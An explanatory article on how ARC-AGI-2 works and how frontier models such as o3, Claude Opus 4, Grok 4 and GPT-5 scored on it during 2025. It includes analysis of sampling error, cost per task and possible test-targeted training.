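# Frontier model results on ARC-AGI-2 during 2025

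## What ARC-AGI-2 asks of a system and how it is scored

ARC-AGI-2 (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that tests how well an AI system can work out a rule it has not met before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, released it on 24 March 2025. AI systems made little progress on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, for about five years after its 2019 release, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% to 88% in December 2024. o3 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The reasoning models the foundation tested for the launch of ARC-AGI-2 scored between 0% and about 4%. The best single model reached 54% by December 2025, and the top score stood at 95.8% in November 2026.

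### What a task looks like

Each task starts with a few demonstration pairs, usually three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input and has to produce its output grid, choosing the height, the width and the colour of every cell. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. An answer is marked wrong if any cell is wrong.

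ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy example with 2-by-2 grids. Each demonstration input has one coloured cell, and the output has that colour in all four cells. The task file stores colours as the integers 0 to 9 and a grid as a list of rows, so one demonstration has the input `[[0, 0], [4, 0]]` and the output `[[4, 4], [4, 4]]`. The test input is `[[0, 0], [0, 8]]`, and the correct output is `[[8, 8], [8, 8]]`.

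A language model usually receives these grids as integers rather than as the pictures people see. EvalScope's *ARC-AGI-2*, a third-party program that gives the tasks to a model and scores the replies, pastes the demonstration grids into a text prompt row by row, adds the test input, and requests a list of rows. Its prompts average about 8,000 characters, and the longest has more than 25,000. On a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 30 numbers apart in the text, so the model has to piece together shapes that a person sees at a glance.

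The tasks need very little outside knowledge. According to the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a solver should know that objects persist, be able to count, and understand basic geometry such as symmetry and connectedness. The rules don't depend on language or facts about the world.

### One task worked through

The public task e3721c99 gives a fair idea of the difficulty. Its grids contain coloured rectangles with holes in them, and any other shape must be given the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The much smaller puzzle below, invented for illustration, has the same rule. Dots stand for the background, and 5 marks the shapes that still need a colour.

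```
Input                  Output
1 1 1 . 2 2 2 2 2      1 1 1 . 2 2 2 2 2
1 . 1 . 2 . 2 . 2      1 . 1 . 2 . 2 . 2
1 1 1 . 2 2 2 2 2      1 1 1 . 2 2 2 2 2
. . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . . .
5 5 5 . 5 5 5 5 .      2 2 2 . 1 1 1 1 .
5 . 5 . 5 . . 5 .      2 . 2 . 1 . . 1 .
5 5 5 . 5 5 5 5 .      2 2 2 . 1 1 1 1 .
5 . 5 . . . . . .      2 . 2 . . . . . .
5 5 5 . . . . . .      2 2 2 . . . . . .
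```

The solver first separates the key at the top from the shapes below it. In the key, the colour 1 shape has one hole and the colour 2 shape has two. The tall shape at the lower left encloses two separate patches of background, so it takes colour 2. The shape beside it encloses a single patch, two cells wide, so it takes colour 1. Matching by outline fails because neither lower shape has the same outline as anything in the key. Counting the empty cells inside each shape also fails, because both contain two.

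This rule is easy to apply once stated. The hard part is noticing that the rectangles stand for something and that the number of holes links them to the other shapes. ARC Prize (2025) used e3721c99 in its launch announcement as a task that no leading reasoning model had solved. The models tried symmetry checks and mirroring, and even recognised which elements connected to each other, but they never treated the symbols as having a meaning. Practice on one such key also helps little with the next, because keys in ARC-AGI-2 take a new form in every task. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) contrasts this with synthetic training puzzles whose colour key always has the same layout, so a model can learn to read it once.

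### Four kinds of rule

Chollet and his co-authors wanted tasks that combine simple ideas in unfamiliar ways, and they describe four ways to do this. One is to have a task define its own symbols, as in e3721c99.

Other tasks require the solver to apply several rules at once. In task 898e7135, the solver crops the grid to a framed rectangle, rescales the coloured objects, and places each in the hole of the same shape inside the frame. Each operation is simple, but they interact because an object fits its hole only after rescaling.

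In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one went. The solver can't work out where a later object belongs without placing the earlier ones, so an early mistake carries through to every later placement.

In task b5ca7ac4, the rule changes with context. The solver picks out shapes and stacks them on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. According to Chollet and colleagues, a model might well work out the stacking but miss the condition that determines the side.

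ARC Prize found that the same models could reliably solve tasks with one rule, or very few, applied across the whole grid, but struggled with tasks that combined several rules.

These categories are loose. The launch announcement has only three of them and puts cbebaa4b under interacting rules, while the technical report treats dependent steps as a separate category. A task can also fit more than one category. The stacking puzzle, for example, also combines two rules if its condition counts as a rule. Any claim that models mastered one kind of task before another therefore depends partly on who classified the tasks.

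### What changed from ARC-AGI-1

The designers kept the old format, and much of what they changed was a response to a flaw in the old tasks. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved 20% of the private tasks. A later analysis found that the entries had together solved 49%, mostly through brute-force program search. Such a program combines simple grid operations such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, tries every combination on the demonstration pairs, and keeps those that reproduce all the outputs. This takes a lot of computing but hardly any insight, so about half of the tasks didn't measure what they were meant to.

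For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in 2020. They also wrote new tasks with larger grids, more objects and more ideas per task, so a search program has far more combinations to try. These changes seem to have made the benchmark harder for such programs. In the technical report's comparison, Icecuber, the winning program of 2020, scores 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Removing the solved tasks guaranteed some of that drop, but Icecuber also failed on nearly all of the newly written tasks, which the designers put mainly into the hidden sets.

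ARC-AGI-1 had other faults. The organisers had used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and disclosed roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks. The public tasks were easier than the private ones, so a score on one set did not reliably predict a score on the other. The organisers had also never tested the hidden tasks on people under consistent conditions. For ARC-AGI-2, they tested tasks on about 400 members of the public and kept a task for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it.

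One change was that the designers studied where the reasoning models of the time went wrong and wrote tasks to exploit those weaknesses. This must explain part of the very low scores that models got in early 2025.

### Three evaluation sets

ARC-AGI-2 has a training set, which teaches the format and the basic concepts, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The training set in the official repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, has 1,000 tasks, some of them carried over from ARC-AGI-1. Some sources list 400 tasks, which is the size of the ARC-AGI-1 training set.

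Anyone can download the public evaluation set, which makes it convenient for research but open to contamination. A model's training data may include the test tasks or material similar enough to raise its score.

The official scores of commercial models come from the semi-private set, which is unpublished. To run such a model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company's servers. It requires each company to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time, which is why the set is called "semi-private".

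The private set is kept offline, and scores on it determine the final ranking in the prize competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entries to the 2025 competition had 12 hours on four graphics processors, with no internet access, to work through the 240 semi-private and private tasks. These limits rule out the large commercial models, so competition scores come from quite different systems.

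The designers sorted tasks so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the three sets. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page, an AI system's scores on the sets should agree about as closely, unless someone has tuned the system to one of them.

### Two attempts, and part marks

A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and the grid counts as solved if either answer is exactly right. This rule is usually called pass@2, and it also applied to people in the human tests. ARC Prize says it allows two attempts because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess, and because the designers may have overlooked other ambiguities. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) includes an example in which a red box turns blue when blue lines meet it. The demonstrations don't show whether the lines must pass through the box or need only touch it.

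The limit applies to submissions, and a system may do any amount of work beforehand. In *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran eight parallel searches on every task and then used voting to select the two answers to submit.

About a third of the tasks that went through human testing had more than one test grid, and the rules for scoring such tasks conflict. Under the repository's rule, a task is solved only if every test grid is right. Under the rule on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the score is an average over all test outputs, so one correct grid out of two still adds to the score. The testing policy for commercial models doesn't cover this case, but the official scores very probably include partial credit. Without it, the lowest possible scores above zero on 120 tasks would be 0.8%, 1.7%, 2.5% and 3.3%, whereas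 the technical report lists semi-private scores of 0.9%, 1.6%, 2.4% and 3.0%.

### Verified scores and cost per task

A verified score is one that the ARC Prize Foundation measured itself on the semi-private set. Under ARC Prize's current testing policy, the score comes from a single run that may cost at most $10,000. The model receives the task and returns a grid. It has no web search, because searches could leak the tasks, and by default it cannot run code. ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model reasons before it answers, so one model can have several verified scores.

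ARC Prize reports each score with a cost per task, which is the money spent on the run divided by the number of tasks. It calculates this from retail prices per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill. If a model writes 30,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, two attempts at one test grid cost 90 cents, plus a little for reading the prompt. Systems in the launch table ranged from $0.08 to about $200 a task. ARC Prize reports cost because brute force could solve any of these puzzles given unlimited money, and a score achieved that way would be weak evidence of intelligence. Retail price is a rough measure of effort, because a company that halves its prices also halves its cost per task without improving the model.

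### How much of a difference is chance

With only 120 tasks, luck matters. Suppose that a system would solve a share p of all the tasks the designers might have written. The 120 in the set are a sample of these, and the score will land somewhat above or below p. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / 120)

At a score of 15.9%, the standard error is √(0.159 × 0.841 / 120), or 3.3 percentage points. At 54% it is 4.5 points. The true share should lie within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 22% for a score of 15.9%, and 45% to 63% for a score of 54%. The formula treats each task as either solved or failed. Part marks narrow the spread a little, so these standard errors are, if anything, slightly too large. At 3% the standard error is 1.6 points, which is consistent with the technical report's advice to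 treat scores below 5% as noise.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. The table applies this formula to rounded scores from the second half of 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think.

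| Models compared | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (10%) and Grok 4 (16%) | 6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4 (16%) and Gemini 3 Pro (31%) | 15 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (31%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (38%) | 7 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (38%) and Gemini 3 Deep Think (45%) | 7 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (45%) and GPT-5.2 (54%) | 9 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
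| Gemini 3 Pro (31%) and GPT-5.2 (54%) | 23 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

The rise over the half-year is far too large for chance. Most of the single steps on the way are not.

This calculation is too cautious, because it assumes that each model faced its own sample of tasks, when they all faced the same ones. If GPT-5.2 solved everything that Deep Think solved and 11 tasks more, luck would be a poor explanation for the gap. The comparison depends on the tasks that only one of the two models solved. If a coin toss decided which model solved each of these, one model would get all five of five such tasks about 6% of the time, and all six of six about 3% of the time. Six tasks are worth 5 points. So a gap of less than 5 points fails the usual 5% test of significance however the solved tasks overlap, and the two-point gap between Grok 4's 16% and the 18% that the best single model had reached by early November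 is not significant. A gap of 13 points or more is significant even on the cautious calculation. Judging a gap between those sizes would require task-by-task results, which have to stay secret for the semi-private set.

Scores also vary between runs of the same system on the same test, because language models generate text partly at random. Qiu and colleagues repeated their runs on the public evaluation set and found standard deviations of about 0.4 to 1.1 points. Their method pools eight searches per task, which evens out much of the randomness, so scores from single runs without pooling probably vary more. The standard error above already includes this variation.

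Chance variation of this size makes one of ARC Prize's safeguards stricter than it looks. ARC Prize accepts a score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private results agree within 3 points, to guard against systems tuned to the public tasks. For a system that can solve 54% of such tasks, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 120 has a standard error of 6.4 points. Unless the matching of the sets removes much of this variation, a system not tuned to the public tasks would fail the check more than half the time.

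## Single-digit scores from reasoning models, March to June 2025

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it published scores for the same systems on both ARC-AGI-1 and the new benchmark, and the systems scored far lower on the new one. o3-preview, an early version of o3, had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low-compute setting, but ARC Prize put it at about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o1-pro, an older and very expensive reasoning model, fell from roughly 50% to about 1%. GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, fell from 10.3% to zero.

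ARC Prize summed up the last result by saying that pure language models score 0%, which was very nearly true. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) lists a launch score of 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that cost less than half a cent per task.

### Where the 4% for o3-preview came from

ARC Prize estimated the 4% score for o3-preview from partial results. It had run the model on 500 ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, and some ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over into ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI never put this version of o3 on sale, so ARC Prize could not run the remaining tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still labels the score an estimate based on partial testing.

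The estimate was probably too high. The tasks written specially to defeat reasoning models were new in ARC-AGI-2, so o3-preview had never been tested on them. The carried-over tasks were older and presumably easier.

The cost of $200 per task was also provisional. o3-preview produced about 335,000 tokens per task at low compute, and OpenAI had not published a price for the model's tokens. For the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize estimated the cost at $200 by using o1-pro's rate. In December 2025 it switched to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for o3-pro, a later model. The updated table in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists the same run at $26 per task.

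### Measured scores in May and June

The first systematic results were only slightly higher than the estimates. No system scored above 3.0% in the table Chollet and colleagues compiled on 14 May 2025. Scores above 5% appeared in June, in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The table below combines both sources. "High" and "medium" are reasoning-effort settings, and "16k" means the model's reasoning was limited to 16,000 tokens.

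| System | Published | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (16k) | June | 35.7% | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| o3 (high) | June | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| o4-mini (high) | June | 58.7% | 6.1% | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (16k) | June | 40.0% | 5.9% | $0.49 |
| o3-pro (high) | June | 59.3% | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June | 33.0% | 3.8% | $0.81 |
| o3 (medium) | May | 53.0% | 3.0% | $2.52 |
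| o3-mini (high) | May | 34.5% | 3.0% | $0.41 |
| o4-mini (medium) | May | 41.8% | 2.4% | $0.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | June | 15.8% | 1.3% | $0.08 |
| Grok 3 (pure language model) | June | 5.5% | 0.0% | $0.14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (pure language model) | June | 4.4% | 0.0% | $0.01 |

The costs for the three May rows come from ARC Prize's posts of March and April, because the May paper gives none.

Because of a price cut, o3 cost a third as much at high effort as at medium. In June OpenAI reduced the price of o3 by 80% without changing the model, according to edwinarbus (2025) in *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, a post on the company's developer forum. The price of output fell from $40 to $8 per million tokens. Ignoring the small charge for reading the prompt, dividing the costs by these prices suggests that o3 wrote about 63,000 tokens per task at medium effort and 104,000 at high. At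 the old price, the high-effort run would have cost about $4.17 per task.

OpenAI marketed o3-pro as a version of o3 that uses even more computing power. It cost nine times as much as o3 on ARC-AGI-2 and scored slightly lower on both benchmarks.

### Timeouts and token use

The high-effort scores for o3 and o4-mini are missing from the May paper because the first attempts to measure them failed. In April, ARC Prize ran both models at three effort levels on 740 tasks from the two benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that most high-effort requests timed out or returned nothing. o3 returned answers for 15 of the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and o4-mini for 11. ARC Prize's testing software kept each request open until the full reply arrived, and long reasoning often ran past the time limit.

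ARC Prize kept these partial runs off its leaderboard, and later results showed that their scores could be misleading because the easier tasks had finished first. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 had answered 37 of 100 tasks at high effort and got 82% of them right, while o4-mini had answered 29 and got 89% right. Their full scores in June were 60.8% and 58.7%. If o3 did equally well on the original 37 tasks the second time, it solved only about half of the other 63. On ARC-AGI-2, o4-mini had solved two of the 11 tasks it answered, or 18%, but its full score was 6.1%. o3 had solved one of the 15 it answered, about 6%, and its full score was almost the same.

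Wrong answers also used more tokens than right ones, and slower replies were more often wrong. This is partly because harder tasks lead to longer reasoning, so the pattern does not show that long reasoning does harm. A model can stop early if it quickly finds a rule that fits the examples, but on a hard task it carries on and often fails anyway.

Comparing effort levels on the same tasks avoids this problem. Where o3 reached the right answer at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high, so the extra reasoning on those tasks was wasted. Over the whole benchmark, though, scores rose with effort. o3 scored 1.9% at low effort, 2.9% at medium and 6.5% at high, while o4-mini scored 1.6%, 2.3% and 6.1%. Each model gained only about five tasks in total, too few to be conclusive, but both improved at every step.

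ARC Prize found that Claude models kept fairly well to the token budgets testers set for reasoning, but Gemini models did not. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.4% and cost $0.80 per task, about the same as the $0.81 it cost on its default setting.

### Are scores under 5% just noise?

Chollet and colleagues advise against treating scores below 5% as meaningful. They think such scores come mostly from crude heuristics or from patterns that happen to fit, and say a consistent signal appears only above 5%. ARC Prize applied this standard in August 2025 to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small experimental network that scored 2%. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize declined to call this score meaningful progress.

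A score of 1% or 2% is not evidence of reasoning, because a system can get one by trying stock operations on tasks that happen to need them. Icecuber, a brute-force search program from 2020, works only this way and scored 1.6%, which equals o4-mini's score at low effort and beats the 0.9% that o1-pro got at its low setting. Random guessing can't account for the "noise" in these scores, since there are 10^100 ways to colour a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours and a random answer has almost no chance of being right.

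Sampling error is a separate reason for caution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) computes standard errors for language-model tests from the central limit theorem, by which averages over many questions follow a bell curve. The method is unreliable when a model solves only a few tasks. For a score of 3% on 120 tasks, it gives a 95% range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to about 6%. *Position* (2025) argues against using the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For four solved tasks out of 120, a score of 3.3%, an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.9% to 8.3%.

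By the coin-toss test from the previous section, a model must solve six tasks to show that it is better than a model that solves none. Six of 120 tasks is 5%, which is consistent with the designers' rule of thumb.

The lower scores were unreliable. At high effort, o3-mini scored 0.0% in the launch table and 3.0% in the May paper. The difference is about four tasks and could be chance. If each of those tasks was equally likely to favor either run, all four would favor the same run one time in eight. An incomplete first run could also explain the difference.

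Scores above 5% still don't make the ranking reliable. Claude Opus 4 led o3 by 2.1 points, or two to three tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by fewer than six tasks, but neither lead is statistically significant. Claude Opus 4's 7.3-point lead over DeepSeek R1 is significant, at about 2.6 standard errors.

### Rank on ARC-AGI-1 was a poor guide

Claude Opus 4 had the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in June, but on ARC-AGI-1 it scored well below o3, o3-pro and o4-mini, and also below Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's cheaper model. Of these five models, o3-pro ranked second on ARC-AGI-1 and last on ARC-AGI-2.

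Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For these five models the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The order on ARC-AGI-1 was no help in predicting the order on ARC-AGI-2. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which came sixth and seventh on both, raises the figure to 0.54. ARC-AGI-1 could still tell a strong model from a weak one, but it could not sort the strong ones.

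The top five scores on ARC-AGI-2 lie within 3.7 points of each other, so their order may be due to chance and is not good evidence that Opus 4 was better than o3 at these puzzles. But o3 led Opus 4 on ARC-AGI-1 by 25 points on 100 tasks, or 3.7 standard errors, and had no visible lead on ARC-AGI-2. Similarly, in the May scores, o3 at medium effort beat o3-mini by 18.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and tied with it on ARC-AGI-2.

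In June, ARC Prize advised using ARC-AGI-1 to compare systems and measure their efficiency, and watching ARC-AGI-2 for breakthroughs. This was sensible, because the low scores on ARC-AGI-2 revealed little about the differences between systems.

### What ARC Prize concluded, and what had happened by December

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize captioned its chart of the scores "Scale is Not Enough". In June, it addressed the idea that letting models reason for longer would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argued that "we still need new ideas for AGI", citing the poor ARC-AGI-2 scores of models from every major lab as strong evidence that they shared the same limitations. It thought the most promising ideas combined neural networks with program synthesis, in which a system searches for an explicit program that solves the task. Program synthesis can work from a few examples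 but has trouble finding long programs, while neural networks make good intuitive guesses but need a lot of data.

The uniformly low scores showed that no lab had a model that could do the tasks in June, but they were weak evidence that the existing approach would fail even with more work. The gains of o3 and o4-mini at higher reasoning effort were, if anything, a small sign that it might succeed.

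In June, Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% at $1.93 per task. By December, Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and GPT-5.2 reached 54% that month. In a review of the year written shortly before GPT-5.2 came out, ARC Prize (2025) said that closing the remaining accuracy gap to the competition's 85% target was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap would still take new scientific ideas. The accuracy gap has since closed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% in July 2026.

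The claim that progress needed new ideas was a poor forecast of scores on this benchmark. One defence is that the labs did have new ideas and kept them secret. ARC Prize pointed out in June that most of the inventive work went into how the models build and combine chains of reasoning, and that the labs don't publish that work. This defence may be right, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

Scale was not enough if it means only training larger language models on more text, and this narrower claim has held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, reports that the newest pure language models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

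In December 2024, ARC Prize suggested that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize estimated that the high-compute version could reach 15% to 20%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. High compute meant 1,024 reasoning samples per task instead of six, and about 172 times as much computing.

Nobody has tested the second forecast. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, which OpenAI had trained partly on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and it used less compute per question. Its 6.5% score is consistent with a ceiling of 30% but is little guide to how the preview would have scored with 1,024 samples. The forecast cost of scoring 15% to 20% was out of date within nine months, when Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high for roughly a thousandth of the cost.

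## Grok 4 and GPT-5: scores of 10% to 18%, July to November 2025

Claude Opus 4's record of 8.6% lasted only a few weeks. On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a reasoning model that scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.17 per task. Opus 4 had cost $1.93 per task, so Grok 4 solved nearly twice as many tasks and cost about 12% more per task.

xAI showed the score on a slide at its launch event, but ARC Prize had measured it. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described the procedure in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. xAI came to the foundation with its own results, and ARC Prize then tested the model on tasks that xAI had no access to and confirmed them. It also approved the slide. Future Timeline's *Grok 4 brings ARC-AGI breakthrough closer* (2025) identifies these tasks as the semi-private set. The score belongs to the ordinary Grok 4. xAI also sold a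 more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers.

### How solid was the lead over Opus 4?

Grok 4 solved about 19 tasks and Opus 4 about ten, a lead of 7.3 points for Grok 4. That is 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance on the cautious calculation, which ignores any overlap between the solved tasks. By the coin-toss test, the lead is significant if Grok 4 also solved at least six of Opus 4's ten. That seems likely, because some tasks are easier than others, so two models will tend to solve the same ones.

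Grok 4 reasoned for longer than Opus 4. ARC Prize had limited Opus 4 to 16,000 reasoning tokens per attempt, whereas Grok 4 had no adjustable limit. At xAI's price of $15 per million output tokens, Grok 4's cost of $2.17 per task pays for about 140,000 tokens. Even spread over two attempts and the occasional second test grid, that is several times Opus 4's limit. Some of Grok 4's lead may therefore come from longer reasoning, and Opus 4 might have scored higher with a larger token limit.

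### What ARC Prize made of the result

Kamradt called Grok 4 the top-performing publicly available model on ARC-AGI and noted that it also beat the purpose-built programs in the Kaggle competition. He said that scores below 10% are noisy, and that Grok 4, at 15.9%, was "showing non-zero levels of fluid intelligence". Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a July 2025 review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these remarks.

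Kamradt's 10% line is twice the 5% that the benchmark's designers proposed in May, and it would class every score from June, including Opus 4's, as noise. Nothing in the statistics changes at 10%, and GPT-5, which scored 9.9% a month later, shows why the line is too strict. Its score is 8.3 points, or 2.8 standard errors, above that of Icecuber, the brute-force program from 2020, which is too large a gap to explain by stock grid operations and luck.

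His remark about fluid intelligence is harder to check because it assumes that xAI had not trained Grok 4 on these tasks or similar ones.

### Reinforcement learning at a larger scale

xAI credited the model's gains mainly to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers software can check. The training then makes the chains of reasoning that led to right answers more likely and the others less likely. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, and which had usually taken most of the computing.

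According to *Grok 4* (2025), xAI had already used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning version of Grok 3 and saw signs that much more of it would help. For Grok 4, it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors. New infrastructure and algorithms made the training six times as compute-efficient. xAI also collected checkable problems from many more fields, having previously relied mostly on mathematics and code. It reported that performance improved smoothly throughout the training run, which used more than ten times as much computing as before.

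At the launch, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said Grok 4 had received ten times more reinforcement-learning compute than any rival model, according to R&D World. Rival labs did not publish such figures, so his claim was at best an informed guess.

It is hard to say which of these changes raised the ARC-AGI-2 score, because xAI changed the amount of computing, the algorithms and the data together and released no scores for versions that differed in only one of them. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* points out that the company had not published a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests, or disclosed its training methods or datasets. xAI also trained Grok 4 to run code and search the web, but this probably had little effect on the score because ARC Prize tests models without tools by default.

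### Did xAI train for the test?

Mowshowitz thought the result was real but suspected that xAI had trained Grok 4 "with a clear eye towards" ARC-AGI-2, though presumably not on the test tasks. He suspected this because the score looked too good compared with the model's other results. Grok 4 ranked 66th in a comparison where people tried models on about 6,000 of their own requests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 12% to 14%, behind o4-mini's 19%.

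The suspicion is plausible because ARC puzzles are well suited to reinforcement learning: a program can check each answer grid cell by cell, and anyone can download the 1,000 training tasks. ARC Prize publishes these tasks for training, so using them breaks no rule, and OpenAI had already trained o3-preview partly on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. But training on such puzzles would make a high score weaker evidence that a model can solve new kinds of problems.

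The evidence for special treatment is weak, however. The organisers of the user comparison blamed Grok 4's low rank on its speed, which does not affect puzzle scores. Mowshowitz also contrasts the 44% that xAI announced on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, with an independent tester's 24%, but the 44% was for Grok 4 Heavy with tools. xAI's own figure for Grok 4 without tools was 25.4%, close to the tester's.

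GPT-5's results a month later also count slightly against the idea that heavy practice on grid puzzles explains Grok 4's ARC-AGI-2 score. Such practice should help at least as much on the easier ARC-AGI-1, where Grok 4 led GPT-5 by only about two points.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, together with two cheaper versions, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.73 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. On ARC-AGI-1 it came close to Grok 4, with 65.7% against about 68%, and was again cheaper, at $0.51 per task against about $1. OpenAI had emphasized ARC-AGI-1 when it presented o3-preview in December 2024, but left the benchmark out of its GPT-5 presentation.

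GPT-5 did only slightly better than o3, which had scored 6.5% at high effort for $0.83 per task. The difference is about four tasks, too few to rule out chance.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, according to Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking)* (2025). In October OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses far more computation on each question, and it took the record with about 18%. GPT-5.1 came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5.1's verified scores as 72.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post that compares leaderboard results, gives its cost as $1.17 per task.

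| Model | Released in 2025 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July | Reasoning always on | about 68% | 15.9% | $2.17 |
| GPT-5 | August | High effort | 65.7% | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5 Mini | August | High effort | 54.3% | 4.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-5 Nano | August | High effort | 16.5% | 2.5% | $0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 32,000-token limit | about 64% | 13.6% | about $0.80 |
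| GPT-5 Pro | October (for developers) | Standard | about 70% | about 18% | about $7 |
| GPT-5.1 | November | High effort | 72.8% | 17.6% | $1.17 |

Doing well at low cost was much harder on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5 Mini scored more than four-fifths as high as GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-1 but less than half as high on ARC-AGI-2. xAI's low-cost model, Grok 4 Fast, had similar results. It scored 48.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about three cents a task, but on ARC-AGI-2 it did only slightly better than GPT-5 Mini did at medium effort.

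The strong models now ranked in much the same order on both benchmarks. Among the five best models in the table, only two pairs swap places: GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5 with Sonnet 4.5. Spearman's rank correlation for these five is 0.8, compared with −0.3 for the five leading models in June. Five models are too few to prove much, but a higher correlation was likely once the ARC-AGI-2 scores were further apart.

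### A nearly flat record

From July to mid-November, the best score for a single model rose from 15.9% to about 18%, a difference well within sampling error. The four best models in the table are less than five points apart, so their scores can't establish which was best at these puzzles.

This was much slower than some observers had expected. In July, Future Timeline thought a model might score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 before the end of the year if the current pace continued. No model has scored 100% yet. The highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* is 95.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

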